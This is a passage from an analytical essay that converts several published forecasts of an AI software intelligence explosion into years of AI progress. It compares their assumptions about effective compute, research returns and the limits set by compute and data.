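The fourth assumption fits badly with Forethought's description of ASARA, whose systems are as capable as the researchers they replace. Forethought says elsewhere that ASARA probably matches top humans at coding but lags behind them in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. If AI started at the level of the median expert, it would use 3 of the 8 OOMs to catch up with the best expert. The remaining 5 would put it ahead of the best expert by 1.7 times the gap between the median and the best.

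These differences matter because some forecasters define superintelligence by the number of gaps. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both from the same group, define a superintelligent AI researcher as two gaps beyond the best human one. Forethought's figure of 2.7 gaps exceeds that threshold, but 1.7 falls short. Both forecasts measure the gap from the median researcher at a leading AI company, who is well above the median of the wider profession. Greenblatt roughly estimates the gap at such a company as 3 SDs. On his figures, 6 OOMs would produce 7.2 SDs, or 2.4 gaps, which is enough, though not by much.

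### Spending the gain on copies or on quality

A company could instead use all six years of progress to run more copies at the same quality and speed. The number of copies would depend on how much gains in training efficiency reduce running costs. By Forethought's estimates, a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models at most 4 times cheaper to run, but only 2 times cheaper if all the savings come from smaller models. A million-fold gain therefore makes models between 1,000 and a million times cheaper to run.

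At the other extreme, the company could use everything to make its AI smarter. Greenblatt guesses that this would raise the gain in quality from 1.2 SDs per OOM to only 1.3 or 1.4.

| Use of six years of progress | Systems | Speed compared with humans | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30,000 | 30 times | none |
| Greenblatt's mixture | 30 million | 120 times | 7.2 SDs |
| All on copies | 30 million to 30 billion | 30 times | none |
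| All on quality | 30,000 | 30 times | 7.8 to 8.4 SDs |

At the lower end of its range, putting everything into copies gives no more systems than the mixture does, and they are slower and less capable. So Greenblatt's figures are optimistic unless developers also find many ways to cut running costs without making models smaller. He expects them to, and the advances he mentions that help only with cost or speed would count. If he is right, putting everything into quality would also be a poor choice, because the company would give up 1,000 times as many copies and four times the speed for about one extra SD.

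Adding more copies also speeds up research much less than proportionally. At Forethought's median value for the returns to parallel labour, 1,000 times as many copies make research 8 times as fast, and a million times as many make it 63 times as fast.

The value of quality is harder to estimate. Answers from researchers surveyed for *AI 2027* imply that a company staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. After publishing the Forethought paper, Davidson combined this with Greenblatt's rank measure. Crossing a gap of 3 OOMs of rank takes about 2.3 OOMs of effective compute, so each tenfold gain in effective compute speeds up research by a factor of about 2.2. If that continued for 6 OOMs, better quality alone would speed up research more than 100-fold, well above the figure for copies. But the survey covers only the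 gap between median and top researchers, and this calculation extends the result by more than two further gaps of the same size.

Forethought's simulation assumes a larger effect. It treats a tenfold gain in training efficiency as equivalent to 100 times as many copies, which makes research 4 times as fast. Davidson called the difference between 4 and 2.2 fairly big and said he might have given quality too much weight. But the 2.2 figure leaves out the extra copies and speed that Greenblatt includes in each tenfold gain. At the simulation's median values, having three times as many copies speeds up research by a factor of 1.4, and thinking 1.25 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 1.1. Multiplying 2.2 by both factors gives about 3.4, which removes most of the difference.

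## Other forecasts expressed in the same unit

Most other forecasts of a software intelligence explosion aren't stated in years of AI progress. Some give a gain in effective compute, some give dates for milestones, and some describe how fast progress would become. Converting a gain takes one division, but converting dates or speeds requires further assumptions, which can change the answer a lot.

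### Forecasts that state a gain

In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* section of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts a decade of algorithmic progress in one year. He estimates that algorithms have recently added about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and compute about the same. At those rates, a decade of algorithmic progress is 5 orders of magnitude, or about five years of overall progress, though Aschenbrenner doesn't state the five-year figure himself.

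He gives 5 OOMs as a minimum. He also compares the gain to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took four years. By that comparison, the gain would count as four years of progress instead of five.

The forecast requires software progress at ten times its recent pace for a year. Aschenbrenner imagines about 100 million automated researchers, soon working at perhaps 100 times human speed, where a leading company now has a few hundred people. He treats this as a million times more research effort but expects it to make progress only ten times faster, which he calls conservative. At Forethought's median value for the returns to parallel labour, a million-fold increase would speed up research 63 times, so Aschenbrenner is more cautious on this point. He is cautious because the supply of compute for experiments is fixed, but he argues that automated researchers could use that compute at least ten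 times as effectively by avoiding bugs, testing ideas at small scale and predicting results in advance. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments should cut compute use by a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also arrive at 5 OOMs, but as an estimate of the room for improvement rather than a forecast. They suppose that a future model, GPT-6 (a placeholder name, used before OpenAI released a model called that), is trained with about 10²⁹ FLOP and is as capable as a person. If a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, this model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, and closing the gap would take five years of progress at the usual baseline. They add that software might stop improving before then. If it is equally likely to stop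 at any doubling, the expected gain is half as large, or about two and a half years.

The paper's main text gives a larger figure. It puts a roughly even chance on AI improving AI leading to accelerating progress, and says this could add a million-fold gain in effective training compute within a decade, equal to six years of progress. The paper's totals don't quite agree, though. Without the feedback loop, effective training compute grows ten-million-fold over the decade. With it, the text gives trillion-fold growth, which implies an extra gain of 100,000 times. The growth rates in the scenario table multiply out to ten-trillion-fold, which implies an extra gain of a million times.

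Either way, the whole decade contains 12 or 13 years of progress, an average of only 1.2 or 1.3 times the recent rate. The average is so low because they expect growth in training compute to slow from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year. They point out that most of the growth could fall within a short part of the decade, but they don't estimate how short, so their forecast gives the total amount of progress but not how compressed it would be. Their "aggressive" scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers is even closer to the recent rate. Training efficiency grows 5-fold a year and training compute 2-fold, which multiply to 10-fold a year, exactly the usual baseline. The technological upheaval they expect in that scenario comes from the enormous number of AI researchers at work, and doesn't require AI to improve faster than it has recently.

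The smallest estimate is from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would get far before running short of compute for experiments. They write in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that it could fizzle out after "less than an order of magnitude" of improvement in efficiency. At the usual baseline, that is less than one year of overall progress, or less than two years of software progress. Their own growth rates, 3 to 4 times a year each for software and experimental compute, give nearly the same result.

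The estimate depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought's simulation sets it to 1. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of compute caps how much labour can achieve. Erdil and Barnett use a value of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and they know of no good estimate for AI research.

A rough calculation shows why 0.7 makes such a difference. If labour (L) and compute (C) have equal weight and both start at 1, then:

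research input = (0.5 × L^(−0.43) + 0.5 × C^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

With unlimited labour, the first term disappears and research input rises to 2^2.33, or about 5 times its starting level, which is the most it can reach while compute is fixed. Suppose each doubling of research input brings 1.4 doublings of software, a figure borrowed from computer vision. As improvements get harder to find, research falls back to its original pace once software has improved by a factor of 5^1.4, or a little under 10. After that, progress continues more slowly than before automation. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result matches the estimate from Epoch AI.

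Forethought summarises the two as sceptical that an explosion would last for more than one OOM, but omits that their ceiling applies only if the elasticity is below 1. The two think a software explosion is unlikely by default, but say the evidence is too poor to rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

### A forecast that gives dates

The median forecast in AI 2027 has eight months between two milestones. The *superhuman coder* can do the coding part of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The *superintelligent AI researcher* is two median-to-best gaps beyond the best human one. Neither definition mentions effective compute, so Forethought estimates the distance between them in a footnote, using a chain of guesses:

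1. The superhuman coder is roughly as capable as ASARA. It is better at coding and perhaps a little worse at coming up with ideas.
2. ASARA matches the average researcher at the company, and the best researcher is about 100 times higher in rank.
3. The median researcher at the company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so two gaps make a factor of a million.
4. Multiplying 100 by a million gives a 100-million-fold improvement in rank.
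5. By Greenblatt's rank measure, this takes about 6 OOMs of effective compute, or six years of progress.

The guesses about rank matter most. If the median researcher is the 100th best in the world and the best is only 10 times higher in rank than the average one, the answer falls to just under four years. With 10,000th and 1,000 times instead, it rises to eight and a half years. The fifth step uses the rank measure far beyond the best human, but it is less shaky than it looks because Greenblatt's other measure gives a similar result. Using his figure of 3 standard deviations for the gap at a leading company, the whole distance is about 8 standard deviations, or 6.7 OOMs.

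In *AI 2027*, AI becomes superintelligent in every cognitive domain five months after the superintelligent researcher appears. Forethought supposes that this adds another four years of progress, for a total of ten years in 13 months. It doesn't derive the four years, but in effect it assumes that progress continues at about the same speed, since six years in eight months is 0.75 years a month, which would give 3.75 years over five months. Forethought calls the estimate very rough, and concludes that its own model gives about a 20% chance of a faster explosion.

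AI 2027 also counts progress in the years that human researchers would need if they worked on software alone. Its median estimates are four years to get from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (with a 15% chance that this step takes none) and 19 more to reach superintelligent researcher. Adding the medians gives about 23 human years. If each brought 0.5 OOMs, like a recent year of software progress, the total would be 11.5 OOMs, nearly twice the 6 in the footnote. The 23 years and the 6 OOMs can both be right only if humans would improve software about 1.8-fold a year over this stretch, much more slowly than they have recently, which might happen if the easy improvements had run out. The 80% interval for the second step alone runs from 2.3 to 380 human years, so the disagreement is well within the uncertainty. At the upper end, even research at 25 times human speed would take 15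 years.

AI Futures Project has since replaced the *AI 2027* model. In December 2025, it pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding by about three to five years, partly because it now expects less help from AI before then. A later start doesn't by itself change how many years of progress the explosion contains.

### A forecast that gives a speed

Chan and colleagues calculate that software progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. The tenfold figure is the pace at that point, not the amount of progress made by then.

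The calculation starts from estimates of λ and β, the exponents in the growth equation, for three fields of AI research. λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, a difference of 0.39, so each doubling of software makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore needs log₂(10)/0.39, or 8.5, doublings, rounded up to nine to simplify the arithmetic.

Nine doublings are a 512-fold gain in efficiency, or 2.7 OOMs, which converts to 2.7 years of overall progress at the usual baseline. They don't state this figure, but it follows from their doublings. Over 17 months, it averages 1.9 years of progress per calendar year, well short of Forethought's three. The first twelve months contain only 3.7 doublings, or 1.1 years of overall progress.

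The year of progress that would then take about five weeks is a year of software progress. At one doubling every 4.5 months, that is 6.3-fold growth, or 0.8 OOMs. This doesn't fit the usual baseline of 10-fold overall growth a year very well, because it would leave compute growing only 1.6-fold a year. If compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year, overall growth in an ordinary year is 28-fold. The nine doublings then equal only 1.9 years of overall progress, and at ten times today's software pace, a year of overall progress would take nine to ten weeks.

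The number of years also depends heavily on where the calculation stops. If each doubling keeps taking 76% as long as the last, software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months, and going from 2.7 to 10 OOMs takes less than two months. Chan and colleagues don't believe this would happen. They say that the returns to research must eventually fall below 1, that nobody knows how much progress will come first, and that models of this kind break down when research labour becomes extremely large. The returns might be below 1 from the start, since two of the three 90% intervals behind their averages include values below 1.

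Their starting point, however, is cautious. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today, even though they estimate that one company's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the few thousand it employs. Forethought, by contrast, begins with a sudden eightfold speed-up when AI takes over the research.

A limit on speed may also come from the feedback loop itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes the doubling time from the *generation time*, which is how long it takes an AI system to produce an improvement and for the improved system to start work on the next one. The two are related by a simple formula:

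doubling time = generation time / log₂(improvement per generation)

A doubling time can shrink towards zero because each generation brings a larger improvement, but progress becomes infinite in a finite time only if the generation time also shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time will shrink this way. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting its own scaffolding, are short, but he expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else improves. If the generation time reaches a minimum and each generation improves on the last by the same factor, growth settles into a faster exponential. Each calendar year then brings the same number of years of progress until software nears its limits.

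Ord doesn't convert his results into years, but if each generation takes a month and doubles effective compute, the twelve doublings in a calendar year add up to 3.6 OOMs, or 3.6 years of overall progress. If each doubling also took at least a month in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, its nine doublings would take 18 months instead of 17, and the rate of progress would then stay at 3.6 years per calendar year instead of becoming infinite.

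Slower generations would have to bring much larger improvements. Training runs can now take three months or more. If each generation took three months, making three years of progress in one year would require a 5.6-fold gain per generation, and making ten years of progress would require a gain of more than 300-fold.

Ord also objects to calling these results an intelligence explosion. In many recent models, better software means more AI labour from the same compute, so he calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats such models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

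### The forecasts side by side

The table converts every gain at tenfold growth a year.

| Forecast | Gain in OOMs | Overall years | Calendar time | Who gives the years | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, lower threshold | 3 | 3 | 1 year | Forethought | About 60% likely; compute fixed |
| Forethought, upper threshold | 10 | 10 | 1 year | Forethought | About 20% likely; limits more than 10 OOMs away |
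| AI 2027, to superintelligent researcher | 6 | 6 | 8 months | Forethought | Guesses about rank |
| AI 2027, to general superintelligence | 10 | 10 | 13 months | Forethought | The same pace continues for 5 months |
| Aschenbrenner in Situational Awareness | 5 or more | 5 or more | 1 year or less | Calculated from his OOMs | Software progress 10 times as fast throughout |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse at Forethought, room up to human learning | 5 | 5 | None given | Calculated from the gain | A model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP matches a person |
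| MacAskill and Moorhouse at Forethought, gain from feedback loop | 6 | 6 | Within a decade | Calculated from the gain | AI progress accelerates, a roughly even chance |
| Erdil and Barnett at Epoch AI | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | None given | Calculated from the gain | Elasticity of 0.7 between labour and compute |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.7 | 2.7 | 17 months | Calculated from nine doublings | Constant returns to research; no shortage of compute or data |

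Some older forecasts can't go in the table because they give only a length of time, which isn't enough to work out how much effective compute would grow. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats a transition of days or weeks from human-level AI to superintelligence as plausible, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) allows for anything from seconds to years. Forethought can still describe its own forecast as slower than Bostrom's fast transitions.

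Different units explain several of the apparent disagreements. Aschenbrenner's decade in a year converts to five years of overall AI progress in one year, which looks much less extreme under Forethought's assumptions. It requires an average software speed-up of 10, and about 42% of the initial speed-ups in Forethought's distribution are at least that high. Similarly, up to the point where Chan and colleagues stop, their tenfold acceleration involves less progress than Forethought's lower threshold and takes longer, although it sounds like one of the most dramatic forecasts.

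Erdil and Barnett expect a gain of less than one order of magnitude, which is small at every plausible baseline, whether the years measure overall progress or software progress alone. Converting their forecast into years therefore doesn't remove their disagreement with Forethought, which is about whether a large amount of AI labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute. Experiments inside AI companies could provide evidence on this question.

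The more optimistic forecasters disagree more about what would happen after an explosion starts than about how fast it would start. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress 5 times faster, compared with 8 times in Forethought's median case and 10 times in Aschenbrenner's forecast. But the multiplier in *AI 2027* rises to 25 by the next milestone, about five months later. If software supplied half of recent progress, fitting six years of overall progress into eight months would require software progress to average 18 times its recent rate. Aschenbrenner doesn't forecast such a rise, but he expects the initial increase in research effort to outweigh diminishing returns for a good number of orders of magnitude. In Forethought's median run, by contrast, progress is already slowing after three months.

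## Why equal numbers of years need not be equal gains in capability

At the usual baseline, three years of AI progress always means a thousandfold gain in effective compute. It means a fixed gain in *capability* only if each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has recently. Forethought states this assumption and says it could be wrong in either direction. Each doubling would improve AI less if AI companies have to spend a lot of compute producing high-quality training data, which they didn't need to do in the past. It would improve AI more if AI systems discover designs that benefit more from extra compute than today's do.

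A one-time loss of training compute to data production would make little difference. A company that moved half of its training compute to producing data would lose 0.3 OOMs, or just under four months of progress at the usual baseline. One that moved nine-tenths would lose a year. A loss that grew with each generation of models would matter more, because every later year of progress would bring less capability than it does now. In a footnote, Forethought suggests treating synthetic data (training data that AI systems produce) as a way to raise effective compute. Under that approach, data that takes a lot of compute to produce lowers the number of years of progress instead of the capability gained in each year.

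The assumption also affects how many years of progress the simulation produces. The simulation treats one doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to two doublings in the number of AI copies. Forethought attributes half a doubling to lower running costs and one and a half to greater capability. If the capability part were half as large, the total would fall from 2 doublings to 1.25, and the median for r, the returns to research, would fall from 1.2 to about 0.75. Software progress would then slow from the start. So if effective compute brought less capability, the explosion would contain fewer years of progress, and each year would bring a smaller gain in capability.

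Forethought represents capability as a single number for how good AI is at AI research. Other abilities may not keep pace. In Redwood Research's post on effective compute, Greenblatt expects that in some fields even an AI far more capable than the best person would not achieve much more than that person. AI research doesn't look like one of these fields, because the best researchers at an AI company get much more done than the median ones. But he thinks the returns to greater capability could still fall sharply just beyond the human range, where there are no people to compare with. He also notes that AI systems can often reach a goal by another route, so weak returns in one field may not hold them back much.

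### More kinds of task, or the same tasks more cheaply

Most models of the explosion combine new abilities and lower costs in one measure of software, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

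Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks, all of which have to get done. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If AI can do a share m of the tasks, then:

research output = [m^(1/σ) × X^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1−m)^(1/σ) × L^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

L is human labour, and X is AI labour, which equals compute multiplied by efficiency. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. The formula applies until AI labour is spread so thinly that people have to help with the automated tasks. Beyond that point, output is L + X.

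Here are some results from the formula, with the human staff's labour set to 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 11 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 315 |
| 90% | 10 million | 366 |
| 99% | 10 | 11 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 7,800 |

Two successive thousandfold gains in efficiency are equal when measured in orders of magnitude, but they can have very different effects on research output. With 90% of tasks automated, the first raises output about 29-fold, while the second raises it by 16% because people still have to do the remaining tenth of the tasks. Increasing capability from 90% to 99% of tasks without any gain in efficiency leaves output at 11, because the same compute has to cover more tasks.

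A self-sustaining acceleration, with fixed compute and a fixed human staff, therefore requires both to improve quickly. Tadepalli gives a condition for each, with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. If either is below 1, it eventually slows progress down, however high the other is.

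### What recent data imply for the two conditions

Tadepalli measures research input by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.36-fold a year since late 2022. He measures efficiency with a weighted average of four estimates. The one he trusts most gets half the weight. It is based on the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test and shows a gain of 3.2 times a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally between estimates for language-model training (2.7 times a year), image recognition (2.5 times) and improvements to language models that save the same proportion of compute at every scale (1.09 times). The weighted average is 2.51 times a year, so the efficiency returns are log(2.51)/log(2.36), or 1.07. With the price-based estimate alone, they would be 1.36.

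No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time:

1. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 6.9-fold growth a year.
2. Software accounts for 46% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and growing compute for the rest.
3. A curve fitted to how long METR's tasks take people shows how much work lies beyond a given horizon. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do.

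Together, these figures imply that software alone shrinks the human-only share 3.2-fold a year, which gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold. The third step has the weakest support, because the curve depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4, still above the threshold.

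Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges for these inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only capability improved fast enough in another 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is too poor to support a precise probability.

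The rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in the yes-or-no result across draws, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

These results are a problem for the unit because a recent year of progress included both kinds of gain. By Tadepalli's figures, one year of software progress made AI about 2.5 times as efficient on tasks it could already do and cut the human-only share by about two-thirds. Software progress that only made AI more efficient could produce the same number of OOMs without enabling it to do any new tasks.

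Forethought can reasonably reply that its simulation starts with AI that can already do every research task, so no human-only tasks remain to limit progress. Tadepalli says his model doesn't suit this situation, since it always leaves some tasks to people. It also treats better work on an automated task as a gain in efficiency, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. And it leaves out compute for experiments. The model is therefore better evidence about the years before full automation, and perhaps about fields outside AI research where AI still can't do every task.

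Full automation doesn't settle how to weigh the two gains, though. Chan and colleagues write that a measure of software quality should in principle include both, but that it is "frustratingly" unclear how to trade one off against the other. They consider two extreme cases. In the first, all progress makes AI cheaper to run, so a company can run more copies. In the second, all progress makes AI more capable, and they assume that this is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Both cases lead to the same equation and the same doubling times. After nine doublings, a company in either case has therefore had the same number of years of progress, but in the first case it has 512 times as many AI researchers of the same ability as before, while in the second it has as many as before and they are much more capable.

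In practice, companies would probably get some of each, as they have in recent years. If the mixture stayed about the same, equal numbers of years would remain roughly comparable. But companies choose the mixture partly based on their needs, and a company trying to speed up its own research might choose differently from one selling a product.

### Matching an old result, or going beyond it

A thousandfold gain in training efficiency can mean that a developer needs a thousandth of the compute to train a model as good as today's. It can also mean that today's compute produces a model as good as one that would have needed a thousand times as much compute with older methods. These two gains are equal only if better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some important methods have saved more in larger training runs.

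Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs before effective limits refers to training better models with the same compute, not to training the same model with less. The difference is large on its own numbers. Suppose ASARA takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. Reducing that by the median distance of 11 OOMs would leave 10¹⁷ FLOP, which the brain uses in 100 seconds if it does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Reducing it by 16 OOMs would leave enough for a thousandth of a second. No learner could become an AI researcher in either time. A model that is better by 11 OOMs, by contrast, is one that would have taken 10³⁹ FLOP to train with ASARA-era software. That may be impossible too, but no similarly obvious limit rules it out.

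Gains of this second kind are very hard to check. To confirm the 11 OOMs, someone would have to train a model on 10³⁹ FLOP with the old software. Researchers usually measure instead how much less compute is needed to reach an existing level of capability, and assume that the same factor applies to better models. Forethought does this too. Its six-month doubling time describes the compute needed for a given level of capability. The approximation is reasonable over one or two OOMs near the frontier, but over ten it relies heavily on returns staying constant.

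Reductions in compute would still speed up research, but by less. If software cut the compute needed to train today's best model a thousandfold without making a better model possible, the model would also take 32 to 1,000 times less compute to run, by Forethought's estimates. Running that many more copies would make research about 3 to 8 times as fast at the median returns to parallel labour. In the simulation, a thousandfold gain counts as a million times as many copies, which makes research 63 times as fast. The same thousandfold gain can therefore have very different effects on research.

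### What a compressed year would lack

Besides the labour and compute in Forethought's model, recent calendar years brought new human-written data, user feedback, larger experiments, more spending on inference (running finished models) and time for people to put new models to use. These other inputs may have produced some of the gains that seem to come from rising effective compute, and three years of progress compressed into one would not include three years' worth of them.

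Data may already be running short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers partly make up for the shortage by having models attempt each problem many times, checking the attempts automatically, and training the models on the results. Forethought expects AI systems to produce better training material than people can, including demonstrations of superhuman work.

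Forethought counts methods such as long reasoning as software, but a model that reasons for longer uses more compute on every problem. In an ordinary year, companies can add chips to supply that compute. During a software intelligence explosion, hardware is fixed, so if AI researchers reason ten times as long, only a tenth as many can run at once, until better software reduces the compute they need. The largest possible experiment also stays the same size, whereas in recent years it has grown several-fold annually.

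Some feedback takes time, and extra labour can't speed it up much. If a biology experiment takes three months and each one depends on the result of the last, researchers can run twelve rounds in three years but only four in one year. AI could design better experiments and run more of them in parallel, but it would still have only four chances a year to learn from the results. Feedback from users is limited in a similar way. If three generations of models come out in one year instead of three, each is in use for a third as long before its successor arrives, and developers have less time to find out where it fails.

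These shortages would probably affect AI research least. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems can quickly test whether a change to AI software speeds up their own work. Developers can also put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, without waiting for customers to adopt it. Slow training runs are the main exception. Repeatedly post-training one model might avoid some of that delay, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

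Progress in biology may depend more on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. Chan and colleagues also think AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. Three years of AI progress in one year might therefore bring about three ordinary years of improvement in programming and mathematics, but noticeably less in laboratory science. Forethought's forecast doesn't rule this out, because its measure of capability covers only AI research. But its conclusion that AI would become significantly superhuman in many broad domains depends on the improvement carrying over to other fields.

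### Progress that may not show up as effective compute

Forethought writes that thirty years of progress in one year would require either a gain of 30 OOMs or a major paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". When Davidson posted the paper online, a reader found this confusing, because if effective compute means the compute that the old methods would need for the same performance, any gain in capability should by definition count as an increase in effective compute. The reader wondered whether Davidson meant that the effective compute might be infinite, because no amount of compute would let the old methods catch up.

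Davidson replied that the result depends on which methods serve as the reference. He imagined a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Effective compute could then grow by more than 10 orders of magnitude as measured by the old methods, which would count as more than ten years of progress. But the gain might be only a couple of orders of magnitude if efficiency were measured within the new paradigm.

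In his example, one doubling in the new paradigm is worth 3 OOMs in the old one, or three years of progress at the usual baseline. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so it is worth about 10 OOMs in the old paradigm, or ten years. A forecaster who still counted one OOM in the new paradigm as one year would report this gain as one year of progress instead of ten.

The reply works only if the old methods could eventually match the new ones. In the reader's infinite case, a new kind of AI could do something that older methods could not do at any scale, so there would be no number of OOMs to divide and therefore no number of years. Even a finite number might be impossible to measure, because nobody could afford to train the old kind of model at the scale needed for comparison.

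### The case for keeping the unit

The explosion can also be measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, which doesn't require choosing a baseline rate. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's post, mostly uses this measure because several methods of analysis apply to compute and don't carry over directly to years. But it depends just as much as years do on constant returns, the mixture of gains and the choice of reference methods, and it means little to most readers. Greenblatt still considers years a reasonable aid to intuition, and his median estimate is about five years of progress.

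Single benchmarks are more concrete, but the result depends heavily on which one a forecaster chooses. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. A thousandfold fall in price would be about three years of progress at the slowest rate and one year at the fastest. Part of that variation comes from hardware and pricing, but even the part due to algorithms depends strongly on the score.

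METR's time horizon covers many tasks and is probably the best single measure for this purpose. But its tasks are unusually tidy, with automatic scoring, a clear scope and little need for outside context. METR rated each task on sixteen features that make real work messy. The average task had 3.2, and none had more than 8. METR's figures for how long tasks take people are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that its latest published suite puts at eight hours or more, only five have times from people who completed them, and the rest have estimates. A software intelligence explosion would soon take AI far beyond tasks of this length.

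Named milestones are less definite than they sound. Forethought calls ASARA "a vague term", because a company could automate AI research by replacing each person with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones. A Forethought footnote considers definitions in which research labour rises by between 10 and 100,000 times. Under a weak definition, the explosion starts early and slowly, while under a strong one, much of it has already happened by the time the milestone arrives. At the simulation's exchange rate between copies and training efficiency, the weak and strong definitions are about 2 OOMs apart, or two years of progress. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give quite different dates for the milestone. A number of years at a stated rate would at least show how far apart their definitions were.
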